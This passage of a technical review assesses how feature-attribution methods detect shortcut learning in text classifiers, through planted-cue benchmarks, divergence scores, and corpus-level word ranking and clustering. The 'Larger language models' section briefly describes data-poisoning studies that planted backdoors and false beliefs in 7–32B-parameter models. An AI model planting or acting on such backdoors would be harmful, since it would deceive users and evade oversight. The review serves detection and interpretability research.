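For example, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". With "zeroa" alone, the sentence keeps its positive label. The two-token shortcuts imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" means little by itself.

Bastings and colleagues used three datasets: SST2, whose sentences average 20 tokens; IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times longer; and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. Adding the synthetic examples made each dataset 20% larger. They trained BERT-base (109 million parameters) and an LSTM (about 5 million) on each mixture.

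To verify reliance, the researchers tested the models on texts that all contained the shortcut and were labeled according to it. Every shortcut model scored at least 99.7%. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in these texts predicted the labels. On ordinary texts, the shortcut models lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average.

The main measure is precision. If $G(x)$ is the set of $k$ planted tokens in text $x$, and $T_k(x)$ is the set of $k$ tokens with the highest scores, then over a test set $D$

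$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|T_k(x)\cap G(x)|}{k}$$

Mean rank, a second measure, is how far down the list a reader must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
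| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.79–0.95 |
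| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |

In these rows, LIME uses 3,000 perturbed texts, with an "unknown word" token as the mask. Integrated gradients uses 1,000 steps and the raw output, with a mask-token baseline for BERT and a zero baseline for the LSTM.

The gradient norm was by far the best method for BERT, although some earlier work had dismissed it because its scores have no sign. Its precision for two-token shortcuts was about 0.5 on the LSTM, which is what a method gets if it always finds one token and misses the other. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let information bypass each layer, make its gradients less noisy. This is a hypothesis, and BERT differs from an LSTM in many other ways.

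Mean rank can reveal failures that are not apparent from precision. For the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB reviews, LIME had a precision of 0.77 on BERT but a mean rank of 97. It usually ranked one planted token near the top but often ranked the other far down. The gradient norm had a mean rank of 2, the best possible.

### Settings that ruin a method

Small changes to a method affected the results as much as the choice of method. Taking the mean of BERT's gradient instead of its norm cut precision from nearly 100% to about 40%, presumably because positive and negative components cancel. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) used the mean and got a precision of only 12% to 13% on single-token shortcuts in SST2. Bastings and colleagues blame the mean for this low precision, but it can't be the whole explanation, because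 their own test of the mean gave 41%.

The results of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. With a zero vector as the baseline, the method did no better on BERT than gradient × input. With padding tokens, precision on SST2 was 0.79 for the single token but only 0.14 for the ordered pair. Explaining the probability instead of the raw output lowered precision for single tokens in the toxicity data from 0.70 to 0.28.

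For LIME on BERT, masking with the unknown-word token usually worked better than masking with BERT's mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning includes the unknown-word token but not the mask token.

The gradient norm had the same precision whether it was used to explain the probability or the raw output. This is because, by the chain rule, converting the output to a probability multiplies all the gradients in a text by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. That factor shrinks as the model becomes more confident, so it can still distort scores pooled across texts. A test of rankings within single texts can't detect this distortion.

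All these results come from one training run per model, on English texts with two classes. The precision figures cover only models that rely on the planted cue, so they don't measure how often a method gives a high score to a cue that the model doesn't use.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but a developer usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation with X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. In each dataset they linked one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

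A spurious score measured how much each model relied on a cue. The score is the share of images that the model switches to the class linked to the cue when the cue is added, counting only images that originally lacked the cue and that the model had assigned to another class. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as shortcut models, and models that scored below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as clean.

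They then tested three types of explanation. Feature attribution, tested in four versions including plain and integrated gradients, produces a heatmap of the image. Concept activation, tested with TCAV, measures how sensitive the prediction of a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most affected a prediction.

For heatmaps, the measures score the similarity of pairs of images, with 1 meaning identical. Adebayo and colleagues call 0.2–0.4 weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for the hospital tag on the three tasks.

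| Comparison | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue: shortcut model's heatmap of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Unsuspected cue: heatmaps of an untagged image from shortcut and clean models | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| False alarm: heatmaps of a tagged image from clean and shortcut models | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
| False alarm: clean model's heatmap of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |

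The heatmaps highlighted a visible tag that the model used, but they also highlighted tags that the model ignored. Guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive signals, did best on the known cue but was the most prone to false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal an unsuspected tag or stripe, but their figures are less clear. The two models' heatmaps of untagged images had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on their own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. To interpret that difference, a user would need to know how much the heatmaps of two clean models differ, and these measures don't provide that comparison.

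When the user tested for each cue, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. Testing only medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal the shortcut. Training-point ranking helped if the user started from an image with the cue, because the top-ranked training images then tended to contain it too.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Among participants who had no hint about spurious cues, the median rating of a shortcut model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation, a difference reported as statistically significant. The explanations made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among those given a hint, the median was 2 with TCAV and 3 with the other explanations.

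Aggregating over a whole dataset makes it more likely that the texts include the cue. If a cue occurs in 0.3% of texts, someone who reads 20 texts has about a 6% chance of seeing it, but a corpus of 10,000 contains about 30 examples. The developer still has to recognise the cue in the ranking. If the cue never occurs in the corpus, it can't appear in the ranking.

### Information that people cannot see

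Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to notice. They replace the human reader with a second classifier, which receives one explanation at a time and predicts whether it came from a shortcut model or a clean one. The divergence score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from models not used in its training, with 0.5 being the accuracy of guessing.

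The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds of explanation, the lowest possible loss of such a classifier, in bits, is

$$\ell=1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{shortcut}},P_{\text{clean}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of explanations. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Real classifiers rarely reach this minimum, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. Because accuracy has the same meaning for heatmaps, concepts and training examples, they can compare the three types directly.

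The experiments also show why a baseline matters. On artificial explanations, an ideal heatmap scored 0.99 on Adebayo and colleagues' measure for unsuspected cues, but pure noise scored almost exactly the same. The divergence score was 0.82 for the ideal heatmap and 0.51 for the noise.

For the main experiment, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones for each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and random noise) on two datasets of simple shapes. They trained the second classifier on 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30. Using heatmaps from integrated gradients, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98% on the other. On the second dataset, it was nearly as accurate for images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class linked to it, where a person would see nothing suspicious.

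The result somewhat supports automated aggregation. On the first dataset, accuracy for such unrelated images was as low as 59% with the square. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 explanations from one model would be right about 97% of the time. But explanations from one model share its peculiarities, so the real gain would be smaller.

But the method needs many models already labelled as shortcut or clean, all with the same cue. A developer with one suspect model and no idea of the cue can't train this classifier. Its output shows only that a model resembles the shortcut models and doesn't identify the cue. The classifier can use any pattern in a heatmap, whereas an average score per word keeps only one aspect of the explanations. The study shows that the heatmaps contain useful information, but it did not test whether a mean or a ranking would recover it.

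### Scores for a word the model never learned

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tested for false alarms in text by adding a cue only after training. They trained TinyBERT, a small BERT-like model with two layers, to label a sentence 1 if it contained "apple" or "banana" and 0 otherwise. At test time they inserted an irrelevant word such as "peach" into 95% of the sentences labelled 1. The word correlates with the output, but the model could not have learned this correlation during training. A high attribution score for "peach" would therefore seem to be an after-the-fact justification of the prediction, which Tan and colleagues call explanatory inversion.

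They combine two measures into an inversion score:

$$IS=\sqrt{\frac{R^2+(1-F)^2}{2}}$$

Faithfulness, $F$, is the average change in output when each word is masked, weighted by the attribution scores. Reliance on outputs, $R$, is the correlation between changes in a feature's score and changes in the model's output when that feature changes. The inversion score ranges from 0 (no inversion) to 1. Adding the irrelevant word raised it from 0.61 to 0.71 for SHAP and from 0.62 to 0.68 for integrated gradients, but only from 0.580 to 0.585 for LIME.

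The formula is hard to justify because a faithful score should change when the output does, so a high $R$ may be desirable. A higher $R$ means less inversion in Tan and colleagues' definition but more in their formula and tables. Most of SHAP's increase comes from $R$, which rose from 0.07 to 0.46. Faithfulness alone shows a milder effect. It fell from 0.14 to 0.11 for SHAP and from 0.12 to 0.06 for integrated gradients, and hardly changed for LIME.

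The text experiment also assumes that TinyBERT ignores "peach". Pretraining tends to give the names of fruits similar vectors, so a model that has learned to react to "apple" and "banana" may also react to "peach". In that case, a high score for "peach" would be correct. Adding "peach" to sentences without either keyword would show whether the word changes the prediction.

Similar experiments with tables and images avoided this problem and also produced higher inversion scores. In one, a bright pixel in the corner drew attribution away from the shape that an image classifier had to recognise. If a text method made the same kind of mistake, pooling would not remove it, because "peach" would get undeserved scores in almost every sentence labelled 1 and would rise in the ranking for that class.

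### Pooling removes random error only

Most of these studies evaluate single explanations, while a corpus ranking pools thousands. To see what pooling changes, write the score of word $w$ in text $t$ as

$$s_t(w)=e(w)+b(w)+\varepsilon_t(w)$$

where $e$ is the word's real effect, $b$ is the method's systematic error for that word, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging over many independent texts shrinks only the random error, so the result approaches $e(w)+b(w)$.

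Suppose a shortcut has a real effect of 0.30 but the method underestimates it by 0.20, while a harmless word has no effect but the method overestimates it by 0.15. With $\sigma=0.2$, the method correctly ranks the shortcut above the harmless word in 43% of single texts, but only about once in 5,000 attempts after averaging over 400 texts. If both systematic errors were zero, pooling would instead make the correct order almost certain.

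Bastings and colleagues' results suggest that more computation doesn't remove some of the error. For the token-in-context shortcut in toxic comments, LIME's precision on BERT was 0.54 with 100 perturbed texts, 0.58 with 1,000 and 0.59 with 3,000. Most of the sampling noise had gone by then, but LIME still missed many planted tokens. Raising the number of steps in integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 also usually made little difference.

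These remaining errors may still differ from text to text, in which case pooling over texts would help. On SST2, gradient × input ranked the single planted token first in only 29% of texts. If a different word came first in each of the other texts, counting first places would put the planted token at the top of the corpus ranking, but if a full stop came first in 40% of texts, the full stop would rank above it. Precision figures don't distinguish these cases because they don't record which wrong words the method selected.

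Bastings and colleagues propose aggregating attribution scores as future work, and Ebert and colleagues later tested their own aggregation method with a planted cue. For other methods and models, a developer can plant a cue, pool the scores exactly as in the real analysis, and see where the cue ranks. Running the same analysis on a model trained without the cue, with the cue added to its test texts, would measure false alarms.

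### Are planted cues easier to find?

A planted cue is usually easier to find than a natural one because it predicts the label perfectly and is independent of the rest of the text. Natural cues have exceptions, and they often occur with other evidence for the label. For example, a high rating in a review usually comes with praise, so the attribution can be split between them. A planted nonsense token also looks suspicious at the top of a list of high-scoring tokens, where a developer may overlook the digit "3". *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between realistic data and known ground truth.

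Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used more realistic cues. They replaced actors' names in film reviews so that one name appeared with positive reviews and another with negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. When the names were in 0.3% of the training reviews, putting the name linked to negative reviews into positive ones lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. When they were in 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor's name. Even a name in 0.1% of reviews, about 25 texts, lowered accuracy by 4 points when one in five of its occurrences had the opposite label.

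A natural cue can therefore affect predictions even if it is rare and imperfect. A rare cue would also be hard to rank, since a name found in 0.1% of reviews appears in only about ten reviews in a corpus of 10,000.

Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the scores of the "bad" actor's name with those of random names across 1,000 positive reviews. This comparison is closer to a corpus statistic than precision on single texts is. LIME and the paper's own method, head-based token attribution, both separated the two sets of scores better than integrated gradients. Head-based token attribution traces the evidence for a label through the attention heads that affect the output most, and it needs one pass through the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. Switching off those heads reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6, so much of the shortcut depended on them. However, the test compares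 the planted name only with other names, so it doesn't show whether that name would outrank "terrible".

The new method may also have a systematic error. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so information about a whole sentence may collect at its final full stop. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the method could then give the full stop a high attribution score. Pooling such scores would rank punctuation higher, even though the model had used the content of the sentence.

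Results for a natural cue are harder to interpret. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested a BERT classifier on 100 IMDB reviews that contained ratings. Removing the rating changed 9% of predictions, reversing it changed 34%, and replacing it with the most extreme opposite rating changed 38%. A gradient method placed a number from 1 to 10 among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64% of reviews, and integrated gradients did so in 78%. Both figures are lower than the best results for planted tokens, but leaving the rating out of the top five may sometimes be correct, because in many reviews the rating did not decide the prediction.

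Tests with planted shortcuts are more useful for rejecting a method than for approving one. A method that misses an obvious planted token in a given type of model is a poor choice for that type, but finding the token doesn't show that the method would also find a rare name or a rating. Most of these tests also use cues that are present in the text. Cues that depend on something being absent may be harder to find. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiments, for example, attribution located the effects of insertions but not of deletions.

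### Larger language models

Tests of word-level attribution on planted shortcuts seem scarce for generative models with billions of parameters. The closest work concerns training-data attribution, which scores training texts by their influence on an output. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on poisoned data. A planted backdoor worked in more than 99% of tests, and never in models tuned on clean data. Planting a false fact about Canada and Korea worked in only 78% to 80% of tests, so even at this scale researchers must check that the model learned what they planted.

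*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) taught language models fictitious facts and tried to trace the models' answers back to the documents containing those facts. The evidence was concentrated in a few tokens of each document, so averaging over the whole document diluted it. Using a different loss for the gradients and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall, the share of the correct documents found, by 35 to 72 percentage points. A rating in a long review poses a similar problem, although these scores measure the influence of training documents rather than input words.

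There is also evidence that planting makes large models unusually easy to diagnose. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have a behaviour or false belief. The researchers measured how fine-tuning had changed each model's internal activations on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, then averaged the changes. These averages indicated the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent that could see them identified the broad objective of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the model.

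Cardozo and colleagues' classifier may have detected a similar general trace of training when it recognised shortcut models from unrelated images. Natural shortcuts, which a model learns along with many other things, may leave weaker traces. When the researchers mixed unrelated texts into the fine-tuning data, most of the trace disappeared, but in some cases the model also learned the planted behaviour less well.

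## Shortcuts found in real text datasets

In a real dataset, researchers have no planted cue to check their search against. They have to notice a suspicious pattern, show that the model uses it, and argue that it shouldn't.

The first searches of this kind used images. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier that was very accurate on photographs of horses. Its heatmaps often had their highest scores in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse.

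They had spotted the tag in individual heatmaps. To search a whole dataset, they developed spectral relevance analysis, which shrinks all heatmaps to the same size and clusters similar ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives one common measure of the similarity between heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$s_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

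where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For horses, the analysis produced four clusters: a horse with its rider, wooden hurdles, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide ones. It also exposed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that preprocessing had added at the edges of the images.

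Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel works for images in which a tag is always in the same corner. A rating can appear anywhere in a review, so researchers working with text usually group attribution scores by word instead of position. They then either rank the words or cluster the texts.

### Ranking words across two corpora

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) rank words in three steps. The first finds words that matter to the model, and the other two try to remove those that are genuinely relevant to the task.

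Their scores come from attention in BERT classifiers. BERT adds a marker at the start of each text, and the classifier makes its prediction from the marker's final vector. The score of token $j$ in sentence $i$ starts from $a_i^j$, the weight that the marker gives to that token in the last layer, averaged over the sets of attention weights. They multiply this by the probability $p_i$ of the predicted class and add a sign:

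$$\tilde a_i^{\,j}=\begin{cases}+a_i^{\,j}\,p_i & \text{if the prediction is positive}\\ -a_i^{\,j}\,p_i & \text{if the prediction is negative}\end{cases}$$

A word's score takes its sign from the model's prediction for the whole text, so even "terrible" gets a positive score in a review that the model classifies as positive. A word's average score therefore depends on how much attention it gets and how one-sided the predictions are for the texts that contain it. If a brand name always has an attention weight of 0.1 and the model confidently labels 90% of its reviews positive, its average score is about 0.08. If the model labeled half of them positive, the average would be zero.

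From the average $\bar a_t$ of word $t$, Wang and colleagues compute

$$I_t=\frac{\bar a_t}{\sum_u \bar a_u},\qquad \hat I_t=\log I_t-\frac{\lambda}{\log(1+c_t)}$$

where $c_t$ is the number of times the word occurs and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on rare words. With $\lambda=4$ and natural logarithms, the penalty is 5.8 for a word that occurs once and 0.9 for a word that occurs 100 times. The rare word then needs an average about 135 times as high to draw level. Wang and colleagues call the results fairly insensitive to $\lambda$, but the top 50 words for $\lambda=4$ and $\lambda=10$ overlap by only 56%.

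The paper defines the average in two ways. The formula in the text divides a word's total score by the number of tokens in the corpus, which ranks words in the same order as a plain sum. The published algorithm divides it by the number of times the word occurs, which favours rare words. Wang and colleagues probably used the algorithm's version. They introduced the penalty because rare words sometimes got very high scores by accident, and their list for the film reviews in SST-2 begins with the uncommon words "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating".

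The other oddity is the logarithm. If the averages of all words add up to a positive total, every word with a negative average has a negative $I_t$, whose logarithm is undefined. The paper doesn't explain what happens to these words. They may have been dropped, since the top words listed for SST-2 and Yelp restaurant reviews include plenty of praise and nothing clearly negative. If so, the method would miss many shortcuts towards the negative class, such as "New York Subway", one of the paper's opening examples.

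In the second step, Wang and colleagues apply the same model to another corpus for the same task. They rescale the scores in each corpus to run from 0 to 1, subtract one corpus's scores from the other's, and rank words by the difference. "Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, so its difference should be small. "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews, so its difference should be large. The difference should also be large for "ambitious", which is rare in restaurant reviews but is a genuine feature of a positive film review.

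The third step tries to separate these cases by replacing each candidate with synonyms drawn from word vectors and two public databases. If accuracy on the sentences that contain the word hardly changes, the method removes the word from the list. A model that relies on the meaning of "ambitious" should treat its synonyms alike, whereas a shortcut may depend on one particular word. Changing "bread" to "loaf" in one kitchen review flipped the prediction from negative to positive, and changing "iPhone" to "ipod" in another flipped it from positive to negative.

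This step is more informative than a ranking alone because it tests the model itself, but it can still miss shortcuts and flag genuine words. BERT represents similar words by similar vectors, so a shortcut may extend to a word's synonyms, in which case replacing the word doesn't change the prediction. A genuine word can also fail the test if its supposed synonym doesn't fit the sentence. The awkward wording of "Keep loaf I made fresh", for example, may have contributed to the flip.

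### What the precision figures measure

To evaluate the lists, Wang and colleagues showed three crowd workers each word and several sentences containing it, and asked whether the word determined the sentiment. If it didn't, it counted as a shortcut. The table gives the share of shortcuts among the top 50 words after each step.

| Dataset | Scoring | Comparing corpora | Replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
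| SST-2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon kitchen products | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For SST-2, this means the list grew from one shortcut to 16. The final lists include "sitcom" and "longest" for films, "patio" and "bartenders" for restaurants, and "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex" for kitchen products. Using integrated gradients instead of attention gave similar precision, 0.34 for SST-2 and 0.60 for Yelp.

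The workers judged whether a word was a legitimate reason for the label, not whether the model used it. A word that the model ignored would count as a success if a faulty attribution score put it on the list. Most words in a kitchen review are unrelated to sentiment, so a random list of nouns might also have scored close to 1.00. Wang and colleagues give no figure for random words. The high precision for kitchen products therefore shows that the list contained few genuine sentiment words, but it is weak evidence that the model relied on the listed words.

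The choice of the second corpus may explain part of the difference between datasets. Wang and colleagues compared kitchen products with electronics, whose reviewers praise and complain in much the same words, so most genuine words cancel. They compared films with restaurants, where even the genuine words differ. But similar corpora also share more artefacts, which cancel too. If customers wrote "5 stars" in both kinds of Amazon review, the comparison would hide the model's reliance on that phrase.

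Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, object that the method assumes one of the corpora lacks the pattern, which is rarely true when the bias comes from a shared way of collecting data. SNLI and MultiNLI, for example, share the negation artefact.

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, avoid the second corpus by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. For each word, they find the 100 words with the most similar vectors in each version. They then measure how differently a classifier $f^*$ labels the two sets of neighbours:

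$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\bigl|f^*(N_i^{\text{before}})-f^*(N_i^{\text{after}})\bigr|$$

Before fine-tuning on SST-2, the neighbours of "Spielberg" included "spiegel" and "goldberg", and afterwards they included "exquisite" and "remarkable". Fine-tuning on a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity changed the neighbours of "Canada" from other countries to words like "stupid" and "ridiculous".

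Annotators judged 53% of the top 50 words for SST-2 to be spurious, compared with the 32% that Wang and colleagues had reported. The two figures come from separate rounds of annotation, so the comparison is rough. Annotators also confirmed "not" as spurious, although removing it from a review often changes the correct label. The score's classifier $f^*$ should come from unbiased data, but for real datasets Chew and colleagues had to use the suspect classifier itself.

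### The occupation study and the cost of masking

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested their method on models that classified short biographies as those of surgeons or other physicians. An earlier research team had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons to encourage models to rely on gender, and had listed 12 words, such as "she" and "mr.", that a model should ignore. Six of the listed words were in the method's top ten, and nine were in its top 50. Because the gender cue was artificially strong, the experiment resembles a test with a planted shortcut more than a search of natural data.

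Wang and colleagues then masked the shortcuts and measured accuracy for men and women.

| Where they masked the words | Men | Women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.0% | 99.5% | 5.5 | 97.5% |
| Test texts only | 92.3% | 96.4% | 4.1 | 94.8% |
| Training texts only | 93.3% | 92.4% | 0.9 | 92.7% |
| Both | 94.5% | 99.1% | 4.6 | 97.3% |

Masking the training texts alone nearly closed the gap, but only because accuracy for women fell by seven points. Accuracy for men fell slightly too. Masking both sets barely reduced accuracy but left most of the gap. The model had no access to the masked words in that case, so the remaining gap must have other causes, perhaps first names or other signs of gender that were not on the list.

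The paper's sentiment models were trained on one corpus and tested on another, in six combinations. Masking the shortcuts in both training and test texts changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +1.4 points. The paper doesn't report how much accuracy varied between training runs, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. If the masked words had been important shortcuts that fail in other domains, masking them should have raised accuracy more.

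### Clustering texts by their scores

Ebert and colleagues cluster texts instead of ranking words. They score the tokens of each text with the gradient norm, because Bastings and colleagues had found it the most faithful method for BERT. They then turn each text into a vector $r$ with one entry for every word or word piece in the vocabulary:

$$r_j=s_{i^*},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_{i:\,t_i=v_j}|s_i|$$

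Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $s_i$ its score and $v_j$ the $j$-th vocabulary item. If a word occurs several times, its strongest score counts. They keep the five largest entries, set the others to zero, and scale the vector to unit length.

The squared distance between two such vectors is

$$\lVert r-r'\rVert^2=2-2\,r\cdot r'$$

so it depends only on the words that both texts have in their top five. If all the top words have equal scores, two reviews that share "/" and "10" are at a squared distance of 1.2, and two with no top words in common are at a squared distance of 2. The rest of the reviews makes no difference. A standard algorithm, k-means, then assigns each text to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats.

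A second version of the vectors multiplies $r$ by the matrix of BERT's word vectors, so that related words such as "3" and "4" count as similar. For comparison, Ebert and colleagues also clustered texts without attribution scores. One baseline weighted words by PMI, another averaged each text's word vectors, and a third used the final vector of BERT's opening marker.

They first tested the method on SST-2 with a planted shortcut, in which two nonsense tokens together determined the label. Of the test sentences the model assigned to one class, 227 contained both tokens. For each kind of vector, the table gives the purest cluster's precision (the share of its texts that contain the cue) and recall (the share of all texts with the cue that are in the cluster). The last column gives the same measures for ratings in IMDB reviews.

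| Vectors | Planted pair | IMDB ratings |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.12 / 0.19 |
| Average word vector | 0.35 / 0.62 | 0.16 / 0.13 |
| BERT's opening marker | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.12 / 0.58 |
| Gradient norm, one entry per word | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.50 |
| Gradient norm, with word vectors | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients, one entry per word | 1.00 / 0.85 | 0.13 / 0.16 |

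Clustering by gradient norm isolated the planted pair perfectly, but so did clustering by the opening marker, which uses no attribution. So the planted test doesn't show that attribution scores are needed. The natural cue distinguishes between the methods much better.

### The ratings in film reviews

For the natural cue, Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 IMDB reviews that their classifier had labelled negative and divided them into five clusters. The largest contained 71% of the reviews, and its strongest words were "terrible", "horrible", "boring", "recommend" and "dull". The strongest words in three others were similar. The fifth contained 5% of the reviews, and its strongest tokens were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2".

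A search for phrases such as "3 out of 10" found ratings in 245 of the 2,500 reviews, or 9.8%. The cluster contained about half of these reviews and almost no others. The opening marker, which had been perfect on the planted pair, did barely better than chance here: 12% of the reviews in its best cluster contained a rating, compared with 9.8% of all reviews. The model's internal summary of a review probably reflects how negative the review is more than which words make it negative.

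Integrated gradients also failed, although they had found 85% of the planted examples. This is evidence that success on planted cues doesn't guarantee success on natural ones. Dividing the reviews into 20 clusters instead of five hardly changed the gradient norm's result, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.47.

Most of the ratings outside the cluster were in reviews with at most one digit among the five highest-scoring tokens. The model may have relied on other words in those reviews, or the scores may have missed its reliance on the rating, so a recall of 0.50 is not necessarily a failure. The high precision shows that the scores picked out reviews with ratings, but not that the ratings decided the predictions. Ross and colleagues' edits provide evidence that they did in a similar model, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues provide it for BERT.

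### Patterns in Wikipedia comments

Ebert and colleagues also studied Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. They plotted 10,000 of them with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together, and noticed a dense group of non-toxic comments that all began with "redirect talk:" followed by a title. Software had generated these comments, which make up about 1% of the dataset. They don't help a model learn to tell insults from ordinary discussion, and they make the test slightly easier.

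A ranking of words by PMI would not have exposed the template, because neither "redirect" nor "talk" is individually associated with the non-toxic class. It is less clear whether the template is a harmful shortcut. The comments are non-toxic, so the model's predictions for them are correct. The shortcut would be harmful if someone could hide an insult by writing "redirect talk:" in front of it, but the plot alone can't show whether this would work.

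Clustering was also applied to 487 test comments that mention "gay", a word that often leads models to label harmless comments as toxic. Some non-toxic groups also had high scores on "homosexual", "sexuality" or "LGBT". The model seems to have learned that such neutral discussions are usually harmless. Unlike an average score for "gay", these groups suggest that a developer who wants to add non-toxic examples of the word to the training data should choose other contexts.

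The same vectors can help explain individual mistakes. The model labelled "dogs pee more than they poo" as toxic, and two of the three most similar training comments were crude remarks containing "pee" with toxic labels. Ebert and colleagues examined 28 misclassifications that puzzled them and found a possible reason for 22 by looking at the most similar training examples. Using PMI vectors instead, they found one for 20, so attribution scores added little here. Using the opening marker, they found one for only six. They acknowledge that judging what is puzzling, or what is a good reason, is subjective. They also inserted and masked the highest-scoring words to test the model's sensitivity to them.

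### What rankings and clusters each reveal

Clustering works best for cues, such as ratings, that consist of several words and affect a distinct group of texts. In the ranking by Wang and colleagues, "/" and "10" would occur in both "2/10" and "9/10". Their scores would be negative in the first and positive in the second, so the average could be close to zero. In a cluster, they appear next to the digits that give them meaning, and the developer can read the reviews it contains.

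Ranking works better than clustering for many unrelated words that each matter in a few texts. A kitchen review might mention Cuisinart or Pyrex but seldom both, so the two brands share no entries in the word vectors of Ebert and colleagues. Clustering would probably group reviews that mention them by their other top words. A ranking lists each brand separately if the brand occurs often enough for a reliable average.

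Rare cues are also hard to find by clustering. A name that occurs in 0.1% of reviews would appear in two or three of the 2,500 that Ebert and colleagues sampled, far too few to form one of five clusters. Using more clusters would help, but would give the developer more to read. Searching for nearest neighbours avoids this problem if the developer already has one suspicious text.

Neither approach detects cues that aren't words, such as word order, length and position. Ebert and colleagues note that their vectors also miss shortcuts that rely on only one part of the input, such as the hypothesis in natural language inference.

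### Word clouds for hidden features

A third option is to group words by the parts of the model that respond to them. In FIND, a system for debugging text classifiers, the groups come from the model's own hidden features. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, used small convolutional networks in which 30 features $f$ feed into the final layer. For each feature, they used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the phrases in the training data that activated it most, and displayed them as a word cloud. Ten crowd workers then judged which class the cloud suggested. If the majority disagreed with the class that the feature supported in the model, the researchers switched the feature off:

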